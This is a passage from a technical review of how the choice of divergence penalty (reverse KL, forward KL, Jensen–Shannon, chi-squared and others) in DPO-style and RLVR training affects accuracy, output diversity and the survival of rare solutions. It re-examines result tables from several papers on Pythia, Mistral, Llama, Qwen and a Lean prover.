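The original test of f-DPO did not match rewards in this way. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. In the table, entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the responses to one prompt share, so a lower score means more variety.

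| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off that a developer can adjust by choosing a divergence. Reverse KL gives the most accurate model but the least varied outputs, while forward KL gives the least accurate model but the most varied outputs.

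The forward-KL model may have stayed varied mainly because it had learned very little about people's preferences. Accuracy in the table appears to mean the share of held-out pairs in which the model ranks the preferred response higher, so guessing would score 50 per cent. All six accuracy figures are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by one pair, and forward KL got 139 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. Ruling out weak learning as the main explanation would require the entropy of the model before preference training and a forward-KL run with a β low enough to reach 67 per cent accuracy.

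Jensen–Shannon hardly differed from reverse KL in entropy, closing only 0.06 of the 0.76 gap between reverse and forward KL. When Wang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4 instead of 1, its self-BLEU was slightly worse than reverse KL's. This is unsurprising because, at equal β, the Jensen–Shannon target keeps less of a disfavoured behaviour than the reverse-KL target. GPT-4 nevertheless preferred the Jensen–Shannon model's answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, so a small difference in accuracy on preference pairs was a poor guide to answer quality.

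The team also compared f-DPO with PPO on film reviews, using GPT-2-large. At the same divergence from the reference model, f-DPO reached a higher reward. PPO became unstable when a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty was subtracted from each response's reward. If the policy has made a response a thousand times less likely than it was under the reference model, the forward-KL term is about 6,900, whereas the reverse-KL term is −6.9. PPO must learn to predict rewards during training, which it can't do well when a few responses have such large values. Moving the penalty from the reward into the loss helped. DPO-style training avoids this problem because it learns from fixed pairs and makes no such predictions.

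### A forward-KL penalty and a forward-KL fit

Minimising forward KL to the target distribution π* covers all of its modes, but the penalty in preference optimization measures distance to the reference policy. Maximising reward minus a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that a forward-KL penalty has no matching equivalence, because for rewards in general the gradient of the whole objective is not a forward-KL gradient towards any fixed distribution.

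The objective's penalty averages over the reference's responses, while its reward term averages over the policy's own. The penalty has the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on samples from the reference, so it supports each response, good or bad, in proportion to how often the reference produces it. If a rare skill should become more common, the penalty supports it only up to its frequency in the reference, and any further increase has to come from the reward term, whose samples rarely include it. GX-Chen and colleagues accept that the objective may still be good, but they warn against assuming that it behaves like forward-KL fitting.

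Fitting a model to π* with forward KL would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, which nobody can draw directly. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that methods such as STaR and RAFT approximate this. These methods sample many responses and fine-tune the model on the ones with high rewards.

*Aligning language models with preferences through f-divergence minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) presents f-DPG, a method in which the developer first specifies a target distribution and then chooses an f-divergence to measure the policy's distance from it. A policy that could match the target exactly would do so under any of these divergences. The choice matters only because real policies can't match the target exactly, and each divergence penalises mismatches differently. Wang and colleagues identify a practical drawback in having to specify the target and estimate its normalising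 constant.

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to preference pairs. It keeps the ordinary reverse-KL target and proves that a sufficiently flexible policy reaches that target under any of the paper's divergences. Even a mass-covering fit would therefore give a rare behaviour only the probability it has under that target. Forward KL in f-DPO can give the behaviour more probability at the same β, because f-DPO changes the target.

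f-PO compares two probabilities for each pair of responses. One is the probability that the preferred response wins according to the policy's log ratios, and the other comes from a reward model or from the label. Using −log u as the function f gives back the DPO loss. Han and colleagues call this reverse KL, because they write the arguments of the divergence in an unusual order, but in the terminology used here it is forward KL from the labels to the policy. DPO therefore has a reverse-KL penalty and a forward-KL fit. That makes it hard to describe the method as mode-seeking without saying which of the two is meant, although the fit here covers the two outcomes of a comparison and not the whole range of possible responses.

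Han and colleagues got their best results on Pythia 2.8B near the mode-seeking end. They used an α of 0.1, which is close to what this report calls reverse KL, while DPO is at the opposite end, with an α of 1. On the Anthropic dialogues, with GPT-4 as the judge, the f-PO model's answers beat the supervised model's 80.5 per cent of the time. EXO, another mode-seeking method, scored 73 per cent, and DPO scored 58 per cent, a figure they took from earlier work. The gains were much smaller on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where f-PO scored 45.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, and the strongest baseline scored 44.7.

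These experiments measure the quality of answers one at a time, so a model that had lost every unusual answer could still score well. The Llama and Mistral runs also provide no evidence about staying close to a reference model, because Han and colleagues replaced the log ratios with a simpler score that doesn't use one.

### Chi-squared and over-optimisation

Other work on divergences concerns over-optimisation rather than variety. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, to limit this exploitation of reward errors, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent. A different penalty is needed because the KL penalty grows too slowly to keep a policy away from responses that the preference data hardly cover.

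Chi-squared alone doesn't meet f-DPO's condition, so χPO adds reverse KL to it. The combined function is ½(u − 1)² + u log u, and its derivative f′ is u + log u. The logarithm still falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, which keeps every response's probability above zero and lets the constant cancel. The u term has little effect when a response becomes rarer but dominates when it becomes much more common. In code, χPO replaces DPO's log u with u + log u.

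When the reward opposes a behaviour, χPO's target preserves only slightly more of it than DPO's does. At β = 0.1, a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent with a reward gap of 1 against it falls to about 1.3 in a million, nearly three times what remains under reverse KL.

The effect is far greater on a behaviour that the reward favours. If the same rare behaviour earns a reward 1 higher than the other responses, reverse KL raises its probability from 1 per cent to 99.5 per cent, but χPO raises it to only 8.7 per cent. This is the protection Huang and colleagues want when the reward model has given the behaviour a high score by mistake, but it also holds back a rare skill that deserves its score. A developer would have to cut β to about 0.01 before χPO's target gave the skill a probability of 90 per cent. A penalty based only on u cannot distinguish a good rare response from an overrated one,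 so making it more cautious about unfamiliar responses always slows the growth of uncommon skills.

### Probability that leaves the pairs

The target formulas assume that training covers every possible response, but DPO and f-DPO train only on the labelled pairs. Suppose the preferred response is as likely as it was under the reference, and the rejected one is half as likely. If training then makes both ten times less likely, the DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio between u_w and u_l. The lost probability goes to responses outside the labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination and blame it for the well-known tendency of DPO models to give longer answers that are no better.

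Other divergences may make this worse. With forward KL, the loss depends on β·(1/u_l − 1/u_w). In the same example at β = 0.1, this value rises from 0.1 to 1.0 when both responses become rarer. Training can therefore lower the loss by making both responses rarer, even though forward KL is supposed to preserve what the reference produced. Jensen–Shannon does the same to a lesser degree. This follows from the formulas, but experiments would have to show how often it happens. Some of the extra entropy in the Pythia test could have come from probability moving to arbitrary text, which the variety scores can't distinguish from useful alternatives.

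Guo and colleagues trace the fault in DPO to an incomplete regulariser. They show that the DPO loss, taken over all possible responses, splits into two terms. One raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how often people prefer it. The other keeps the policy near the reference. This second term needs no labels, so it could apply to every response, but ordinary DPO computes it only for the labelled ones. Their method, proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), restores the rest by treating all unlabelled responses as one large response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

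With the complete regulariser, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every unlabelled response by the same constant, so a rare method that appears in none of the pairs would keep its probability relative to other unlabelled responses. PRO's shortcut fixes only the total probability of the unlabelled responses, so a rare method could still disappear if other unlabelled responses gained the probability it lost.

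The published tests measure answer length and quality. On Pythia 6.9B, the DPO model's answers became much longer during training and won fewer comparisons, while the PRO model's answer length and win rate stayed about the same. On a test of following explicit instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 29.0 when trained with PRO on pairs and 19.2 when trained with DPO. These results support restoring the regulariser, but the tests were not designed to show whether uncommon answers survived.

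### When reverse KL gave the most variety

One set of experiments contradicts the usual ranking of divergences. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) trained models by self-play, in which a model generates several responses to a prompt and a small preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Many self-play methods don't penalize the model for moving away from the reference model. *RSPO* added a penalty and compared several divergences on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Self-BLEU was measured on 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. The win rates below are corrected for length.

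| Penalty after three rounds | Win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Forward and reverse KL together | 35.4% | 0.714 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |

Reverse KL gave the most varied responses and raised the win rate well above that of the model trained without a penalty. Tang and colleagues explain that reverse KL can preserve several modes when the reference policy gives all of them high probability. The formula for the target distribution supports this explanation. Without a penalty, only the reward determines which responses remain likely.

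The result is weaker evidence against forward KL. The table has no row for forward KL alone. Tang and colleagues also had to estimate forward KL from the current policy's responses, weighting each response by how much more likely it was under an earlier distribution, and they capped the weights to keep training stable. A nearly lost behaviour needs a very large weight, which the cap prevents, and five responses per prompt would almost never include such a behaviour anyway. The version of forward KL in this experiment therefore lacked the strong pull on lost behaviours that is the main argument for using it.

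The strengths of the penalties also differed. Tang and colleagues tuned each one for performance, and the combined penalty gave forward KL a weight of 0.1 and reverse KL a weight of 0.5. Some of the differences in variety could come from how closely each setting kept the model to its reference. Variety under reverse KL also grew from round to round, with self-BLEU falling from 0.747 to 0.730 and then 0.691. This is odd because a penalty that only preserved the reference's variety would slow a decline, not cause an increase. Without the starting model's score, we can't tell whether training recovered variety lost in the first round or produced variety the model never had.

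Reverse KL alone was also the best penalty for quality on two other models. It raised the corrected win rate from 38.8 to 43.7 per cent on LLaMA-3-8B and from 50.5 to 51.8 per cent on Gemma-2-2B.

### Weighting entropy separately

To make DPO more mode-seeking, Omura and colleagues give the entropy part of reverse KL its own coefficient, α, in a method called H-DPO. This α is unrelated to the one in α-divergences. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a lower value makes the policy more concentrated. The target becomes

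π* ∝ π_ref^(1/α) · exp(r/(αβ))

Every f-divergence keeps equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as the reference, because the factor u that multiplies each reference probability depends only on the reward. H-DPO with α below 1 shifts those proportions toward the more common response. Suppose two methods earn the same reward and have probabilities of 1 and 99 per cent under the reference. The rarer method falls to 0.6 per cent at α = 0.9 and to 0.3 per cent at α = 0.8.

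Omura and colleagues tested H-DPO on Mistral-7B. At α = 0.9, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26.4 to 28.8 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. At α = 0.95, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 28.8 to 30.7 per cent, a clearer gain. Outputs became less varied, as expected from H-DPO's target, with self-BLEU at a temperature of 1 rising from 0.326 for DPO to 0.364 at α = 0.9. Omura and colleagues regard a sharper policy as an advantage, since developers often lower the temperature at inference, and they report that H-DPO also improved pass@k in mathematics. A sharper policy can do well on pass@k if each attempt is more likely to succeed, or if the developer samples at a higher temperature to compensate.

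Setting the same coefficient, α, above 1 instead moves equally rewarded responses closer together in probability, which no f-divergence penalty can do at any β. At α = 1.2, the rare method's probability in the target rises from 1 per cent to 2.1 per cent, and in Omura and colleagues' tests this setting had the lowest self-BLEU, at 0.252. However, the entropy term favours every improbable response, including badly written and incorrect ones, so the reward has to push those back down.

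## Do other divergences preserve more solutions in online training?

In online training, the developer can choose which responses the penalty averages over. *The Choice of Divergence* describes DPH-RL (diversity-preserving hybrid RL), a form of RLVR that applies a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to answers the model wrote before training. Models trained this way solved more problems in repeated attempts than models trained with reverse KL. But DPH-RL also has the model rehearse its own correct answers and drops the penalty on hard problems, so the divergence may account for only part of the gain.

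### Rehearsing mastered problems

Before training starts, the base model answers every training problem eight times. A problem counts as mastered if Llama gets at least six answers right, or Qwen at least seven. The team then samples one more answer to each mastered problem and stores it if it is correct.

During training, the harder problems get the usual reward with no penalty. For the mastered problems, the only loss is the divergence from the reference model, calculated on the stored answers and weighted by a coefficient η that plays the role of β. Each step combines 2,048 new responses to harder problems with 256 stored answers. The reference model has already scored the stored answers, so it doesn't need to run during training.

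With forward KL, the second loss is −log π of the stored answer plus a constant, which makes it ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The team acknowledges that this is experience replay, an old method of preventing forgetting. With one stored answer per problem, the loss keeps falling until the policy gives that answer a probability of 1, so variety has to come from the range of answers stored across problems. The Jensen–Shannon loss is lowest when the stored answer has its original probability, so it moves the answer's probability back to that level and no further.

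Neither loss protects rare skills on the harder problems, where they matter most. A problem that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts almost always falls into this harder group, to which no penalty applies. If a rare method appears in 1 per cent of the answers to mastered problems, about 22 of Llama's 2,248 stored answers would contain it. Rehearsing those 22 might also help the model keep the method for harder problems, but only through shared parameters.

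### What happened on database queries

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only a dataset called Bird, to turn questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. A program ran each query and checked the result. The team then tested the models on Bird, on a second SQL dataset called Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with looser clipping and no KL penalty, and the reverse-KL run used DAPO's settings. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most probable token. The mathematics column averages pass@k scores with k between 8 and 64.

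| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@8 | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.62 |
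| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 69.2 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.82 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

On Spider, DPH-RL with forward KL lost much less coverage than the standard methods, and in mathematics it lost none on average. Its small lead over the base model in mathematics comes entirely from solving two more problems on the 30-problem AIME 2024. On Bird, both main versions of DPH-RL beat the base model at pass@8 but fell below it at pass@16, so they reduced the loss of coverage without eliminating it.

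The same table undermines the claim in *The Choice of Divergence* that reverse KL "actively accelerates" the loss. Compared with DAPO, which differs only in having no penalty, reverse KL raised pass@16 by 2.8 points on Bird and 3.9 on Spider. It did worse only in mathematics, by 4.2 points, and almost half of that gap comes from four problems on two small competition sets. The experiments also used the standard GRPO implementation, so the gradient may have been closer to forward KL.

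Results on other models are consistent with this. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on mathematics, average pass@k was 68.0 with both reverse KL and DAPO, 70.4 with forward-KL DPH-RL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon DPH-RL. For Llama trained on mathematics, reverse KL scored 49.6 and GRPO 51.8, while the two DPH-RL versions scored just over 54 and the base model 55.1. On a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, DPH-RL raised pass@16 on Bird from 79.8 to 80.8 with forward KL and to 81.9 with Jensen–Shannon, but there was no reverse-KL run for comparison.

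A smaller test provides the most direct evidence about modes. The team built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five distinct styles, trained it further, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most answers were in a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture. If the forward-KL model also rehearsed stored answers, it kept training on examples of all five styles, which could explain the result even if mass-covering played no part.

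### Divergence or rehearsal?

A clean test would apply reverse KL to the same stored answers and the same division of problems as the forward-KL run. *The Choice of Divergence* does not report such a test. Its closest run is DPH-RL with α = 0.2, which is close to reverse KL and uses the same stored answers, division of problems and η as the forward-KL run.

In mathematics, replacing the ordinary reverse-KL penalty with this near-reverse-KL rehearsal raised the score from 48.5 to 57.9, and moving from there to forward KL added another 3.1 points. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the first change, which stayed close to reverse KL. On Spider, however, the near-reverse-KL version scored about the same as the ordinary penalty, and the whole 5.6-point gain came from moving to forward KL.

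That second result and the steady rise in Spider scores with α may not be due to the divergence alone, because α also changes the strength of the rehearsal. The next table shows how hard each loss pushes up the log probability of a stored answer, relative to forward KL. The figures are calculated from the formulas and include the experiment's values of η, which were 0.2 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.01 for the others.

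| Stored answer's probability | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as under the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% of it | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 50% of it | 0.37 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10% of it | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.7 | 1 |

Forward KL pushes at full strength even on answers whose probability has not fallen, and ten times as hard as the α-divergences on answers that have lost a tenth of their probability. The forward-KL model may therefore have kept more solutions only because its rehearsal was stronger. Separating this explanation from an effect of the divergence itself would require tuning η for each divergence until the models reached the same reward.

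Jensen–Shannon was the only DPH-RL version that the team tested at several strengths. On Spider, it scored 80.8 at η = 0.01, no better than reverse KL, and 84.1 at η = 0.2.

The weak run had so little rehearsal that it was close to DAPO trained only on the harder problems, yet it beat DAPO by 4.1 points on Spider. Forward-KL DPH-RL beat DAPO by 9.0 points, so nearly half of that advantage could come from no longer applying the reward to problems the model has mastered. This is plausible because GRPO tends to keep reinforcing common methods on nearly mastered problems. On Bird, the weak run scored slightly below DAPO, so the benefit may be specific to unfamiliar databases.

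### How much to rehearse

The team also varied the threshold for counting a problem as mastered, using Jensen–Shannon divergence throughout. In the last row, every problem receives both the reward and the rehearsal.

| Correct answers needed, out of 8 | Problems rehearsed | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 87.2 |
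| 7 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| 5 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 88.9 |
| Full data | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

The full-data version had the best pass@k on both datasets and the worst greedy scores. It was also the only version to beat the base model at pass@16 on Bird. It is the most interesting version for rare skills because it was the only one in which the model rehearsed correct answers to problems it seldom solved. Its greedy score on Bird was about 5 points below the best version's, though still 15 points above the base model's.

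*The Choice of Divergence* recommends against storing answers to problems the base model rarely solves, for two reasons. If the model solved a problem once in eight attempts, storing only that success gives a biased picture of how it answers. The policy can also reduce both losses by memorising the stored answer. The recommended setting rehearses only problems the base model solved in all eight attempts, and stores all eight answers. This gives 5,536 stored answers, more than twice as many as a threshold of six correct answers gives, which may be why it preserved more coverage with fewer problems.

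Pass@16 on Spider changed by 6.2 points when the model rehearsed different data under the same divergence, and by 5.6 points when the divergence was switched from α = 0.2 to forward KL. A developer who wants to preserve uncommon solutions should therefore choose which answers to store at least as carefully as the divergence applied to them.

### Filtering the base model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, start by choosing the distribution they want. Their target takes the base model's answers, removes the incorrect ones and keeps the rest in their original proportions:

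p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · v(y)

where v(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The base model conditioned on correct answers is the policy that RL can converge to in the proof by Shenfeld and colleagues, and it is the limit of the usual RLVR target as β goes to zero. The usual target comes close to this policy well before the limit. For a problem that the base model solves 1 per cent of the time, the target at β = 0.1 gives wrong answers only about 0.45 per cent of the probability and keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target is sound and that diversity is lost because training approaches it by reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues change the target itself with a reward adjustment called MARA. The two positions are closer than they look, because a right-or-wrong reward has none of the small differences that a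 low β would magnify.

Their method, α-DPG, samples answers from the current policy and gives each one a reward that depends on how its probability compares with the target:

(p/π)^(1 − α) − 1

Here α runs in the opposite direction from DPH-RL's, so 0 is forward KL and values near 1 approach reverse KL. Suppose the base model solves a problem by a common method 9 per cent of the time and by a rare one 1 per cent of the time. The target gives them 90 and 10 per cent. If the policy has drifted to 98 and 0.1 per cent, the rare method is a hundred times less likely than under the target. If we treat each method as a single answer, the formula gives the rare method a reward of 99 at α = 0 and the common method about −0.1. At α = 0.999, both get almost exactly 0 and wrong answers get −1, which is equivalent to rewarding correctness alone.

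Such large rewards make training unstable, so Kruszewski and colleagues cap them at 10. The cap weakens the training signal most when the skill is rarest. Without the cap, the average upward pull on the rare method would stay near 0.1 however rare the method became, because the reward would grow as fast as the method's probability fell. With the cap, the pull is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.1 per cent and 0.00001 at one in a million. At those probabilities, the policy would seldom produce the method even without the cap.

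A small example from the paper shows how α trades an even spread across correct answers against accuracy. There are three possible answers, two of them correct, and the target gives each correct one half of the probability. One policy gives all three answers about equally often, so it is right 66 per cent of the time. Another is right 90 per cent of the time but gives one correct answer eight times as often as the other. Under forward KL, the even policy is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.42 against 0.57. At α = 0.5, the more accurate policy is closer, with a divergence of 0.58 against 0.75. As α approaches 1, the comparison depends almost entirely on how often each policy is correct.

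### Precision and coverage in formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. They sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. The last column shows the entropy of the lemmas used in the proofs, and higher entropy means more variety.

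| Training | Pass@1 | Problems solved in 256 attempts | Variety of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 173 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 162 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, reverse KL at β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 174 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 176 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 177 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 172 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 172 | 3.16 |
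| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 163 | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 163 | 2.54 |

At one extreme, training near reverse KL gave the most reliable prover but lost about ten problems that the base model could solve. At the other, training near forward KL lost none overall but raised pass@1 by less than half as much.

GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty came very close to the forward-KL end of the α-DPG range. It solved three fewer problems than the best α-DPG run, and its proofs used a slightly wider range of lemmas. The three-problem gap could be due to chance. Even if α-DPG solved every problem that GRPO did, so that they differed on only three, two equally good models would split those three to none a quarter of the time. Among the problems that the base model could solve, both left only three unsolved. A strong enough reverse-KL penalty therefore protected coverage here, although its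 gradient may have been closer to that of forward KL, as in the SQL experiment.

The target distribution gives all of its probability to correct answers, but the forward-KL model was right only 62 per cent of the time. It may have kept its variety because it moved less far from the base model, which may also be true of the forward-KL model in the original f-DPO experiment. The fairest comparison is between runs with similar pass@1. At α = 0.96, the prover was about as reliable as GRPO without a penalty and solved ten more problems, but at α = 0.97 it solved only one more. Such a small change in α shouldn't make that much difference, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

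α-DPG builds on f-DPG, and in both methods the choice of divergence matters only because training stops before the model reaches the target distribution or because the model can't represent it. Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually during training to find out which reason applies. They note that their evidence covers only one task and one base model.

### A theorem against fixed penalties

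*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) argues that no fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can be relied on to preserve several strategies. The paper counts two solutions as the same strategy if an update on either one raises the probability of both, and if both respond in nearly the same way to updates on other solutions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the strategies defined this way roughly matched the solution methods that a language model identified.

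The theorem treats training as a choice among strategies, each with a fixed average reward R. The policy maximises its average R minus β times its divergence from a reference policy that gives every strategy nonzero probability. As the gap between the best and second-best rewards grows relative to β, the probability that the optimal policy gives the best strategy approaches 1.

How large the gap must be depends on the divergence. For two strategies that are equally common under the reference, the target formulas give the gap at which the better one reaches 99 per cent:

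| Divergence | Gap needed | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon, as f-DPO scales it | 3.5β | 0.35 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6β | 0.46 |
| Forward KL | 49β | 4.9 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1. A forward-KL penalty at β = 0.1 would then prevent this much concentration, as would a reverse-KL penalty with β above 0.22. The theorem shows that a weak enough penalty fails, which GX-Chen and colleagues had already shown for reverse KL. It doesn't show that a strong penalty must fail, and one worked in the Lean experiment.

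The theorem also assumes that the mix of solutions within each strategy stays fixed, including the proportion of wrong answers. Under this assumption, training can reduce a strategy's failures only by making the strategy less likely. The ordinary RLVR target doesn't have this restriction, so it can remove the failures and keep the successes. Huang and colleagues claim this approximation only for a number of training steps far smaller than the number of tokens in a solution.

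### From lost strategies to lost accuracy

*All Work and No Play* argues more broadly that losing strategies eventually destroys accuracy. One theorem states that GRPO, DAPO and the related algorithm GSPO concentrate each problem's probability on a single strategy. It assumes a small learning rate, long solutions and accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1. Another gives a minimum number of strategies a model needs for a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that training must eventually push the model below this minimum, and that accuracy then collapses.

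The minimum is too low to support that conclusion. It counts strategies for different problems separately, so a model with exactly one strategy per problem has 500 strategies on a test of 500 problems. For 80 per cent accuracy and four equally likely strategies per problem at the start, the formula in the proof requires only about 185 strategies. A model can therefore lose three of its four strategies on every problem and still satisfy the bound. This agrees with Lochab and colleagues' result that a policy can earn full reward while always repeating one correct solution.

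The proofs also appear to use incompatible estimates of how far one update moves the policy. In the proof that strategies concentrate, the relative change is on the order of the learning rate times the square of the solution's length, which is about 1 for a learning rate of one in a million and solutions of 1,000 tokens. In the proof of the minimum, it is on the order of the learning rate alone, or about 0.000001. Huang and colleagues take the conflict between concentration and limited movement as a sign that accuracy must fall, but it could equally mean that one of the estimates is wrong.

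Their experiments give better reason for concern. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Accuracy often rose for a while and then dropped abruptly, with or without a penalty. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy, averaged over four attempts, and includes results for Mesh Learning, their own remedy. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

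| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.3 | 21.6 | 62.5 | 13.7 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with KL | 43.3 | 40.0 | 82.2 | 42.3 |
| GRPO with Jensen–Shannon | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.8 | 44.8 |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

A Jensen–Shannon penalty had no consistent advantage over a KL penalty or no penalty. Huang and colleagues cite DPH-RL as the source of this baseline. If they added the penalty without the stored answers, the result would support the view that rehearsal accounted for much of DPH-RL's effect.

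These scores measure reliability, so they can't show how many rare solutions survived. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with strategies. The starting GPQA score was 13.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests that many answers were unfinished or in the wrong format.

### Balancing named strategies

In Mesh Learning, a stronger model writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each problem before training, without calculations or answers. The policy then produces a separate group of solutions from each description, which ensures that it tries methods it would rarely choose unprompted. At test time, the policy has to propose a method itself.

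The other part is a penalty that keeps the methods growing at the same rate. For each method, the training code measures growth as the average log probability of its correct solutions under the policy minus their average under the reference. It converts the growth figures into shares that add up to 1, and the penalty is the KL divergence from equal shares to the actual ones. Suppose the correct solutions of one method have gained 2 nats and those of the other three have gained nothing. The first method's share is then 71 per cent and the others have just under 10 per cent each, so the penalty favours raising the other three relative to the first. If all four gain equally, the penalty is zero, however far the policy has moved from the reference.

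This divergence averages over the equal shares, so it is mass-covering in the same sense as forward KL. More importantly, it is computed over a short list of methods, so two rewordings of one proof count as the same method, whereas an ordinary penalty treats them as different responses.

GRPO with the descriptions alone scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2026, the same as without them. Adding the balancing penalty raised the score to 56.7. Huang and colleagues report that, with 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning led the other methods by 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025, or roughly nine or ten problems out of 30. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the lead was about 7 points, or two problems.

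The larger gap is hard to explain by chance, but it compares Mesh Learning with runs that had often collapsed, so it may reflect greater stability as much as the survival of particular methods. The balancing penalty also relies on comparing correct solutions, so it cannot strengthen a method the policy never succeeds with. Nor does it directly protect a rare method missing from the four descriptions.

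## Is changing the reward or the data a better remedy?

A developer can keep the reverse-KL penalty and still protect rare behaviours by changing the reward for them or the text the policy trains on. *SAGE* gives one reason to consider these changes. It groups forward KL and other f-divergences with methods that loosen the policy's tie to the reference model, and warns that loosening it can raise pass@k but often leads to reward hacking or lower pass@1.

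### Equal probability for every good answer

Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), the reward adjustment proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, aims for a target in which all good answers are equally likely. The developer sets a reward threshold τ. Among the sampled answers that score at least τ, the training code picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, while every answer y at or above it receives

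r(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The usual target weights each answer y by π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). MARA changes the reward so that π_ref(y) cancels and every good answer gets the same weight as a chosen good answer z, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β). Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 9 per cent and another 1 per cent, and both have a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the usual target gives them about 90 and 10 per cent. MARA raises the rarer answer's reward to 1.22, and the target then gives each of them 50 per cent.

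The adjustment also changes the training signal. Subtracting the KL penalty from the new reward leaves r(z) + β·log π_ref(z) − β·log π(y), so a good answer receives more reward the less likely it is under the current policy. If the probabilities of the two correct answers have drifted to 98 and 0.1 per cent, each sample of the rare one receives 0.69 more than a sample of the common one at β = 0.1, but only 0.007 more at β = 0.001.

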